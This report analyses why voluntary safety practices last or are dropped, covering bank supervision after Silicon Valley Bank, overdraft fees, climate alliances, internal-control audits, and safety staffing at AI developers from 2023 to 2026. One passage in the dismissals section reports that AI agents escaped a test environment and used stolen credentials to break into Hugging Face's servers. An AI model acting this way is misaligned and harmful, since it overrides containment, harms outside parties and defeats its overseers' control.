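The inspector general's summary mainly blames the bank's managers, who pursued growth without adequate controls, and supervisors who did not adapt as the bank grew. It does not name the 2018 relief law as a cause. But the full report lists the framework that followed the 2018 law and the 2019 rule among the reasons supervision did not keep up, along with too few examiner hours, examiners' inexperience with large banks and the pandemic pause. The inspector general and the Barr review therefore differ mostly in emphasis.

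The think tank American Action Forum disagrees more sharply. In *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley*, it accepts that managers and supervisors failed, but argues that the third main cause was inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening, not the 2018 reform.

Barr was hardly neutral. His review criticised a change in supervision that began under his predecessor, and he had been in charge of supervision for the bank's last eight months.

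The best argument against blaming the relaxed rules is that the bank broke rules that still applied to it, so its managers might have neglected stricter ones too. It went without a required chief risk officer, and its liquidity planning did not meet guidance that covers banks of every size. From July 2022 it also had to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stress, but it apparently did not.

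But closer supervision could have exposed the problems sooner. Examiners in the lighter program had given the bank their highest rating for liquidity, and the new team found basic flaws in the same area within a year of taking over. In 2018 the bank was a quarter of its later size, and it would have had years to correct the flaws if a similar team had arrived then.

The timing does not settle the dispute. The bank's securities grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021, mostly while supervision was light. But the bank removed its hedges and changed its models in 2022, even though supervisors were by then spending far more hours on it than before.

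The 31 open findings also support both sides of the current debate. About 13 concerned data, computer systems or access to those systems, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate models, which supports Bowman's complaint that examiners spread their attention too widely. But supervisors had identified serious weaknesses in liquidity and risk management more than nine months before the failure and did not force the bank to fix them in time, a problem that a shorter list of findings would not have solved.

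### Whether the bank kept its controls in form only

In 2021 an outsider could have confirmed that the bank had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, limits on interest-rate risk and an internal audit department, but none of them restrained it much. The risk committee received reports that the interest-rate measure was over its limit, but the reviewers found no evidence that managers had told the full board. The staff who were supposed to challenge the bank's financial decisions mostly collaborated with the people making them. Internal auditors had been reporting problems with the interest-rate models since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get them fixed.

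This is close to retention in form only, but the bank seems never to have built a strong risk function that it could later weaken. The reviewers concluded that the function had been too weak even when the bank had $50 billion in assets. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

The case shows that a bank can have the required structures without their having much influence, and that a legal duty to fill a post may have little effect if supervisors choose not to enforce it. It cannot show that lighter regulation turns working controls into ones that exist in form only. A study of that question would need to start with banks whose risk functions were strong before the relief, and then track how often those functions changed a decision.

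### Supervisory cuts since 2025

The Federal Reserve's plan to cut its supervision division by about 30 percent applies to its Washington headquarters. The regional Reserve Banks carry out most examinations, so the plan does not necessarily mean 30 percent fewer of them. Changes at the other bank regulators affect examiners' work more directly.

On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted standards that focus examiners on material financial risks and limit how far back they can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A month later, OCC head Jonathan Gould said he was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The field-office studies are particularly relevant to this limit because they also involve a reduction in examiners' direct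 contact with banks.

Under a new housing law, as many as 188 community banks may also qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every year, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*.

Regulators have also lost staff. Ryan (2026) describes shrinking workforces at the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC in *The oversight gap*, and urges financial firms to do more of the checking themselves. In 2025, the FDIC planned to reduce its staff by about 1,250, or roughly a fifth. In May of that year, Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Paul Atkins told Congress that his agency had gone from about 5,000 employees to 4,200. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, lost about a fifth of its staff during the 2025 fiscal year.

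The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer lending rules, attempted the deepest cut. In April 2025 it tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but a federal judge quickly blocked the plan. That month, its chief legal officer also told staff to halve the number of examinations.

The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, as Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports. The concern is that these policies could prevent supervisors from keeping up with risks from artificial intelligence.

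It is too soon to tell how banks have responded. The stress-test surveys and the job cuts at Wells Fargo and Citigroup are not conclusive. After field offices closed, banks' capital took about a year to fall and failures took two to three years to rise. If banks respond to the OCC's new limits at the same pace, the effect on capital would appear in late 2027 and any extra failures in 2028 or 2029.

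Even then, the effect will be hard to isolate. Regulators are also changing the capital rules, so banks may hold less capital whether or not examiners visit. Gopalan and colleagues were able to compare national banks with state-chartered ones under other supervisors, but those supervisors are now pulling back too. The longer examination cycle may offer a better test, because researchers could compare the community banks that newly qualify for it with slightly larger ones that still have yearly examinations, and check whether their dividends and capital diverge.

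## Voluntary practices in finance that lasted and voluntary practices that were dropped

Firms also adopt safety practices that no law directly requires, often because they expect a law or hope to avoid one. Four examples from American finance had very different outcomes: lower overdraft fees, climate alliances, audits of small companies' internal controls, and the supervision that investment banks accepted from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2004.

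### Lower overdraft fees

A bank charges an overdraft fee when it pays for something that a customer's balance does not cover. A customer with $30 in an account might buy $40 of groceries and owe the bank a $35 fee. If the bank refuses the payment instead, it may charge a non-sufficient funds (NSF) fee. Overdraft revenue reached $12 billion in 2019, according to Kurzendoerfer's *Surveying The Changing Overdraft Fee Landscape*.

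Large banks began cutting overdraft fees in 2021. Ally ended its fees that June, Capital One and Citibank did the same in 2022, and Bank of America lowered its fee from $35 to $10. No rule required this, but in December 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned that it would look more closely at banks that relied heavily on the fees. Kurzendoerfer thinks regulatory scrutiny probably explains the changes of 2022 and 2023. EMARKETER's *The overdraft fee fight died with a whimper* points to competition from online banks that charged little or nothing. Ally acted before the CFPB's warning, so competition probably played some part.

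The fee cuts were expensive. The Congressional Research Service reports that overdraft and nonsufficient funds (NSF) revenue at larger banks fell by 50 percent between 2019 and 2023. Pandemic relief payments caused some of that decline by leaving customers with more money in their accounts, but a bank that lowers its fee gives up revenue every year it keeps the fee low.

In 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that would have limited most overdraft fees at large banks to $5. Congress overturned it in 2025 before it took effect, using a procedure that also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation, so banks had little reason to fear that the federal cap would soon return. If cost were the only factor, the keep-or-cut inequality would imply that they raised their fees again.

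Most of the reduction in overdraft revenue has lasted so far. The 20 largest consumer banks took in $4 billion in overdraft fees in 2025, 6.2 percent more than in 2023, according to *Overdraft Fees Rising In Absence of CFPB Rule* (2026), a brief by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. If revenue had fallen by 50 percent by 2023, a 6.2 percent rise since then would leave it about 47 percent below its original level. This is a rough estimate because the two percentages cover different groups of banks. Consumer prices rose by nearly 6 percent over those two years, so revenue barely changed after inflation.

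NCLC blames the rise on weaker federal pressure, but based on its figures, the top 20 banks' revenue appears to have grown only about 2.5 percent in 2025. More than half the increase probably came in 2024, while the CFPB was still working on its cap. The largest percentage increase was at USAA Federal Savings Bank, which serves military families and introduced overdraft fees in late 2023, well before the pressure eased.

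BMO is a clearer case of reversal. It had cut its overdraft fee from $36 to $15, and its overdraft revenue fell from $27 million in 2023 to $2 million in 2025. In 2026 it raised the fee to $20 and began charging customers who were overdrawn by more than $20, rather than $50. The new fee is still only a little over half the original.

Banks' fee policies are a better measure of whether they kept their fee cuts than revenue, which also depends on how often customers overdraw. Capital One, Citibank, American Express and Ally still charge no overdraft fees, and none of the 20 largest consumer banks charges a nonsufficient funds (NSF) fee. Some banks never cut as deeply. Wells Fargo was still charging $35 per overdraft in early 2025, according to Money, and collected $924 million in fees that year.

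NCLC also estimates that all banks and credit unions together took in $12.4 billion from the two fees in 2025. This estimate covers more institutions than the figures banks report to regulators, so its similarity to the 2019 level doesn't establish that revenue has returned to that level. It also assumes that fees across the industry grew as fast as they did at the top 20. Reversals at credit unions will now be harder to detect because their federal regulator has stopped collecting data on overdraft revenue.

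### Climate alliances

The Equator Principles are a voluntary standard for judging the environmental and social risks of large projects, such as dams and pipelines. Citigroup helped launch them in 2003 but left the group of signatories in March 2024, as did JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. By then Texas and West Virginia had begun to deny state business to financial firms they judged to be boycotting fossil fuels.

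The Net-Zero Banking Alliance asked more of its members, who promised to set targets for cutting the emissions financed by their loans and investments, aiming to reach net zero by 2050. The United Nations Environment Programme helped set it up in 2021, when investors and governments were pressing banks for climate plans, though no US regulator had threatened to make membership compulsory. Membership peaked at nearly 150 banks, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

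Membership required staff to measure emissions and report on progress. In principle, it could also have meant giving up a great deal of lending to oil and gas companies. But the economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in European lending data that banks with net-zero commitments did not cut their lending to high-emission industries more than other banks did.

Political pressure then turned against membership. Some US lawmakers alleged that it broke antitrust law, so banks risked a penalty for staying (Insurance Journal, 2025). The six largest US banks all left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just after the presidential election. Canadian banks followed (ESG Dive, 2025), and HSBC and Barclays left in summer 2025.

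The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by asking less of them. In April 2025 it gave banks more flexibility over their climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). In August its steering group asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN body behind the alliance. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on October 3, 2025. Its guidance is still available, but banks don't have to report whether they follow it.

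Some kinds of climate work were more likely than others to continue after banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Emissions targets were promises to outsiders, and banks dropped some of them quickly. Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions and its interim targets for particular industries about two months after leaving. But Citigroup said when it left that it was still committed to net zero.

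Measuring climate risk protects the bank itself, a benefit that an emissions target may lack. A mortgage lender that knows which houses are likely to flood can avoid losses whatever it thinks about net zero. In October 2025 US bank regulators withdrew their two-year-old principles on managing climate risk, which removed one reason to measure it. European supervisors still expect this work from the banks they oversee, including the European subsidiaries of American banks. Banks have probably kept more of this work than of their emissions targets, but they do not publish how many people do it or how often it changes a loan.

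### Audits of internal controls

Internal controls over financial reporting are the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment may not also record it. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an outside auditor to test these controls every year and report the results, in addition to the managers' own report.

The SEC has applied section 404(b) since 2004 to companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares. It planned to include smaller companies but kept postponing the date until Congress permanently exempted them in July 2010. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted how many exempt companies paid for the audit anyway. The table gives the figures from GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) and percentages calculated from them.

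| Year | Exempt companies | Had the audit voluntarily | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6,333 | 80 | 1.3% |
| 2008 | 5,915 | 256 | 4.3% |
| 2009 | 6,285 | 435 | 6.9% |
| 2010 | 6,166 | 350 | 5.7% |
| 2011 | 5,459 | 299 | 5.5% |

The number peaked just before the requirement was due to apply and fell by 31 percent over the next two years. GAO thinks some companies had probably been preparing for the requirement, which would explain the drop. But the 2011 total of 299 was still more than three times the 2005 total. The totals do not track individual companies, so some of the 299 may have been new adopters.

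A later exemption is a better test of retention because it released companies that already had the audit. In March 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from the audit. Many were developing drugs and had little to sell yet. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) estimated that each newly exempt company would save about $110,000 a year, or a quarter of its audit fees. The savings were noticeable for these companies, which had a median of about 85 employees.

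McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues found in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (2019, last revised 2024) that companies exempted from the audit rarely chose to keep it. Fewer than 6 percent of all exempt companies, including those that were never required to have the audit, had it in 2024, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026).

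Poor visibility does not seem to explain this. Since April 2020 companies have had to tick a box on their annual report to show whether an auditor tested their controls, but the voluntary rate is no higher than it was around 2010. Investors may not care enough. One commenter told the SEC that investors rarely ask small biotechnology companies for the audit. In interviews for GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), representatives of two rating agencies said that a voluntary audit would raise their confidence in a company's accounts, while another said it might not affect the company's rating.

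Managers of exempt companies must still report whether their controls work, but no auditor has to check their assessment. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates the resulting savings and losses between 2007 and 2014. Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees. But some had weak controls that they did not disclose, and their failure to fix them lowered operating performance by $719 million. Their share prices also took longer to reflect the problems, delaying a $935 million fall in market value.

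The $935 million should not be added to the $719 million, because it measures a delay. The delay harmed people who bought shares before the problems came out and helped those who sold. Every exempt company saved on fees, but the losses were concentrated at those with hidden weaknesses. A manager who believes the company's controls are sound will see only the saving, and one who suspects otherwise may prefer not to have an auditor look. Low voluntary uptake is therefore poor evidence that the audit is worth less than it costs. The loss figures are estimates, since nobody can directly count weaknesses that companies did not disclose.

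McCallen and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about the 2020 exemption. They compared companies below the $100 million revenue limit with those just above it and found no rise in reported weaknesses, accounting errors or unusual accounting adjustments. The count of reported weaknesses excludes any that managers missed or concealed, but the other two measures might have detected them. The results may also differ because these companies' controls had been audited recently, and because a company with almost no sales has fewer ways to misstate its revenue.

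The share of mid-sized filers with ineffective controls fell from 12.8 to 9.1 percent after the exemption. Audit Analytics' *Major Improvements Seen in ICFR Due to Filer Status Change* attributes part of the drop to companies leaving the mid-sized category, which can lower the rate even if no company improves its controls.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60 percent of those still required to have the audit. It expects some to continue voluntarily because they have already paid the start-up costs. These companies are larger than those exempted in 2020, so the fee would be a smaller burden. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, argued in *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) that the exemption may be too broad. Its members would lose fees, but few companies kept the audit after 2020, which is consistent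 with its concern.

### The SEC's supervision of investment banks

Before 2004 no US agency supervised the parent companies of the large independent investment banks. The European Union had decided that foreign financial groups operating there would face additional European oversight unless they had comparable supervision at home. The SEC created its Consolidated Supervised Entities program to supervise the parent companies, and Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

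The five firms let the SEC examine their entire corporate groups, reported to it regularly and agreed to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a period without new borrowing. In exchange, the SEC let them use their own risk models, which generally lowered the capital their brokerage subsidiaries had to hold. Joining may have saved the firms more than it cost them.

All five firms stayed in the program until 2008, and none left while it was still an independent investment bank. The program still did not prevent some of them from collapsing. Bear Stearns was above the program's minimum capital ratio shortly before JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it in March 2008. The SEC's inspector general later found that staff had noticed the firm's heavy concentration in mortgage securities and weaknesses in its risk management, but had not made it reduce the risk. The New York Times reported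 that the agency had assigned seven people to examine the parent companies, which together had more than $4 trillion in assets.

SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the program on September 26, 2008. By then Lehman had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which put them under mandatory supervision by the Federal Reserve. Cox concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the SEC had less authority over the firms because they could withdraw whenever they liked.

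Cox had an interest in blaming the program's design rather than his own agency's management of it. Supervisors with full legal powers also failed to make Silicon Valley Bank fix known problems in time. The firms borrowed heavily, but several had borrowed about as heavily, relative to their capital, in the late 1990s, which weakens some critics' claim that the looser capital calculation was to blame. The program's record better supports the conclusion that a voluntary arrangement can keep all its members without restraining them than the conclusion that compulsory supervision would have saved Bear Stearns.

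### Which features separate the survivors

The table compares the four practices. The ratings are judgements, and "rivals' conduct" means how much a firm's reason to continue a practice depends on what its competitors do.

| Practice | Running cost | Visibility | Dependence on rivals' conduct | Political exposure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower overdraft fees | High, in lost revenue | High, to customers | High | Moderate; critics attacked the cap, not banks with low fees | Most of the cut, as of 2025 |
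| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Low, unless targets restrict lending | High, to investors and politicians | High | High; lawmakers attacked membership itself | No alliance; some banks' own targets |
| Voluntary 404(b) audit | Moderate, but heavy for a small company | Low before 2020, moderate since | Low | Low | Fewer than 6% of exempt companies |
| SEC supervision of investment banks | Low, after the capital benefit | Low; most findings were confidential | Low | Low until 2008 | Nothing; the SEC ended it |

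The practices that lasted were not consistently cheaper to run than the ones that were dropped. Lower overdraft fees cost banks the most but have lasted best, and banks left the alliance even though membership was cheap. However, most small companies dropped the 404(b) audit when they could save a quarter of their audit fees, which gives some support to the model's prediction about cost.

Whether a practice lasts may depend on who is watching and what they can do about it. Visibility alone does not explain the results either, since overdraft fees and alliance membership were both easy to see. A customer who pays an unexpected $35 fee can move to a bank that charges none. Investors can see whether a company has had its controls audited, but few appear to reward it for doing so. The people watching the alliance most closely included politicians who wanted banks to leave.

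Once several large banks had stopped charging overdraft fees, any bank that raised its own risked losing customers to them. When the largest US banks left the climate alliance, the remaining members had less protection from criticism and less reason to think their promises would affect the industry. Competition may therefore preserve a practice that customers value and enough rivals have adopted, but a practice that depends on solidarity among firms can collapse after a few leave.

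Political exposure explains the alliance better than the others. The antitrust allegations created a penalty for having a practice, which the keep-or-cut inequality omits, though it includes a penalty for lacking one. Banks could avoid the threat by leaving the alliance while keeping any climate work they found useful. Overdraft cuts carried no such risk, because the politicians who opposed the federal cap did not object to a bank choosing to charge less.

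Four cases can only suggest a pattern. Lower overdraft fees are the only clear survivor, so anything unusual about them could be the reason they lasted. For instance, they are the only practice here that mainly benefits ordinary customers, and the only one a bank can continue without paying staff to carry it out. They have also lasted only a short time since Congress overturned the cap, and more banks could still follow BMO. The SEC's program is hard to compare with the others because its members never decided to drop it.

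A wider set of cases would probably weaken any simple rule about visibility. Many small banks, for example, have kept running stress tests that no law requires and that their customers never see.

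## Safety staffing at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

No law requires an AI developer to employ a certain number of safety staff or to disclose how many it has. Safety teams are therefore another voluntary practice, and outsiders have trouble observing them. The available figures are rough estimates or answers to a questionnaire that companies can leave blank.

### How many people work on safety

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column of March 18, Olson (2026) gave a "rough estimate" of safety staffing at the leading developers. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, reports that she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or about 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 people the four employed. Mentat puts OpenAI at about 200 and xAI at two or three, which would leave roughly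 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

A count of the whole field gave much lower figures for the same companies. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. It estimated that 40 of them worked at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

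The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, surveys AI developers and asks for the name, purpose and approximate size of each technical safety team. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), xAI reported three safety engineers and one person in product safety. OpenAI said it had several teams but gave no number, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, considered the answer confidential. In the December 2025 edition, Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people, while OpenAI and Anthropic named teams without giving their size.

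Companies gave no fuller answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams, and only Z.ai gave a number. xAI was one of four companies that did not respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Developer | Field estimate, 2025 (technical staff) | Olson's count, March 2026 | Answers to the survey |
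|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 | Teams named, no number |
| Anthropic | 40 | about 170, with Google DeepMind | Teams named, no number |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | about 170, with Anthropic | No answer on teams |
| Meta | 5 | not counted | Teams named in 2026, no number |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 | 4 in July 2025, no number since |
| Z.ai | not listed | not counted | 20 to 30 in December 2025, "10+" in July 2026 |

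OpenAI's safety staff probably did not grow from 15 to 200 in half a year. The field estimate was meant to count people who research safety full-time. Olson did not disclose a method, but the 200 may well include people who test products, block harmful requests or work on policy. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse questions about explosives could count as safety staff under one definition and product staff under another.

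Z.ai's two answers are also hard to compare with each other. Its earlier figure of 20 to 30 people covered an evaluation team, a safety team and a team that refines models after their main training. The later "10+" covered only a "Safety Center". The company may have cut staff or just counted fewer teams.

The field estimate is also weak because it relies on an AI research tool to find organisations and on their websites to estimate staff numbers. One commenter objected that it counts only people at organisations known for AI safety, which leaves out many academics and others who do the same work without using the label.

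### Why the number can rise while the share falls

OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Evans (2026) summarised in March. If about 200 of the 4,500 worked on safety, their share was 4.4 percent. If OpenAI then hired another 80 safety staff, a 40 percent increase, the share would still fall to 3.5 percent at 8,000 employees. OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff to keep the share constant.

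This has probably happened across the industry, because the companies have grown so quickly. The Information reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. By mid-2026 Anthropic had roughly 5,000, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). Many of the new employees sell products, run data centres or handle customers' accounts, and hiring them does not make a company less safe.

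The number of safety staff is the better measure of whether a company has cut its safety investment, but their share of all staff matters more if safety work has to keep up with the number of models and products the company releases. Neither measure includes computing power, which safety researchers need to run large experiments.

Headcounts also exclude work that a company automates or pays others to do. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that an AI system monitors its internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Its nonprofit foundation has promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, with "AI resilience" as a core area. Some of that money will fund safety research by people OpenAI doesn't employ.

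### The Superalignment team and its computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

This promise was smaller than it sounds, because it covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If capacity later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2 percent of the total. OpenAI never explained how it would measure the 20 percent, or whether the team would receive it evenly or mostly towards the end, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

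OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also said his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving the 20 percent of computing power it had been promised.

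If that is right, OpenAI underfunded the team before closing it. This fits the model's prediction that companies cut the less visible parts of a safety investment first, since outsiders could see the team but not its computing budget. But OpenAI may never have provided the promised budget, in which case it had less to cut than its announcement implied.

More researchers left that summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the number of staff focused on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo had resigned because he had lost confidence in the company, so he was not a neutral witness. However, OpenAI has not published its own count.

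Some of the Superalignment team's work continued. OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into other research groups, and in both December 2025 and July 2026 it listed "Automating Alignment" among its safety teams and projects. The team's central plan had been to build an AI system that could do alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems follow human intentions. The survey answers do not show how many researchers now work on automating alignment.

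### OpenAI's later closures and the merger of safety into research

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to do independent research and said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. His colleagues moved to other teams.

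In February 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members. The company called this a "routine reorganization", according to Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*. The team's leader became "chief futurist" and the other members took different jobs. The team had mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so closing it probably removed little technical safety work.

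The July 2026 changes affected many more people. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety and research teams under a single executive, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety teams since 2024, was leaving. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader.

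A merger like this need not reduce the number of safety staff. Glaese had led OpenAI's alignment work, and safety researchers who work closely with the people training a model may find it easier to change the training. But the merger makes OpenAI's safety staff less independent, because they now answer to an executive who is also responsible for research, and therefore for progress on the models they are supposed to check. Bank rules protect the independence of risk staff by giving the chief risk officer a direct line to the board's risk committee.

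### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and designed safeguards against them. The company still seemed to be investing in this work in December 2025, when it advertised for a head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July as it streamlined the company before going public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, adds that nobody appeared to have lost their job. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate parts of the work, such as biological and cyber risk.

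OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson told Constantin that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI and the newspaper agree that the company divided the work by subject, and disagree mainly about whether the result still counts as a team.

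If each subject kept its staff and budget, OpenAI closed a team without cutting its work. But the split may make it harder to notice when a model's abilities are dangerous in combination. For example, a model might break into a laboratory's computers and then design a pathogen with the data it finds there. Two specialist groups could each judge their own part acceptable and miss the combination, unless Jain or someone under her is responsible for looking at both.

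The survey answers cannot settle this. OpenAI listed "Preparedness" among its safety teams and projects in the July 2026 edition, but it sent its answers before the reported change. A missing name would not prove that a team had closed either, because OpenAI left preparedness off the list in December 2025, the same month it was advertising for someone to lead that work.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

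That July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not describe what they had done. It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

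Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems could still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

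Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an investigator useful information, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have published enough to decide between the two accounts.

The three fired researchers were a small part of a safety staff of about 200. The larger risk is that others will keep their concerns to themselves, which a headcount would not show. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reported the researchers' warning of a "chilling" effect on employees.

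### Growth and cuts at other developers

Anthropic gained some of the people OpenAI lost, including Leike. It names groups for alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally), testing for dangerous abilities, and safeguards. It announced its safeguards research team in 2025, when federal pressure on developers was low. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led that team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The team continued after he left, as Anthropic still named it in its July 2026 survey answers.

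Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the company's legal duty as a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty gives directors a reason to defend safety spending, but sets no minimum for staff or computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates how much the company would give up for safety. A document meant to attract investors would probably do so whatever the company intended.

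Salaries probably don't limit Anthropic's safety work. Mowshowitz puts its revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 500 safety staff at $1 million each, a hypothetical but generous figure, would cost less than 1 percent of annual revenue. The computing power they use and any release delays they cause could cost far more. An AI developer that wants to save money on safety therefore has more to gain from limiting what its researchers can do than from dismissing them.

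Google DeepMind has published better evidence of growth in safety staff than most developers. Its safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. Together, these increases nearly doubled the team's size. The company has given no comparable figure since, and it did not describe its teams in the 2026 survey.

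Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to work on generative AI products. In 2025 it created a new alignment and safety group, which had five people according to the field estimate. By 2026 it reported having one team for preparedness, testing and alignment and another for AI security.

Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in March 2023 as part of wider job cuts. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and in 2024 it said the number of people working on responsible AI had risen from 350 to 400, more than half of them full-time. That is more than Olson counted at four companies combined, which suggests Microsoft used a much broader definition.

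xAI reported having four safety staff in July 2025, so even small losses matter. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who had worked on safety at the company had left. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI, but it relied on public information because the company had not answered its survey.

### Whether the cuts followed deregulation

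If lighter regulation caused developers to close safety teams, closures should cluster in 2025, after the federal executive order was revoked that January and before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The table lists the main closures and mergers alongside the regulatory pressure at the time.

| Date | Event | Regulatory pressure in the United States and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft dismisses its ethics and society team | Low, with no federal duties specific to AI models |
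| November 2023 | Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team | Rising, weeks after the executive order |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | Rising, with California's SB 1047 under debate |
| October 2024 | OpenAI closes AGI Readiness | Mixed, weeks after the veto of SB 1047 but with the executive order in force |
| February 2026 | OpenAI dissolves Mission Alignment | Rising, a month after SB 53 took effect |
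| July 2026 | OpenAI merges safety into research | Rising, weeks before the EU gained enforcement powers |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly disbands its preparedness team, which it disputes | Rising, days before the EU gained enforcement powers |

None of the seven events happened in the 2025 window. The closure of the AGI Readiness team comes closest to fitting the deregulation explanation, but no bill had required the team, so one veto is a weak reason to close it.

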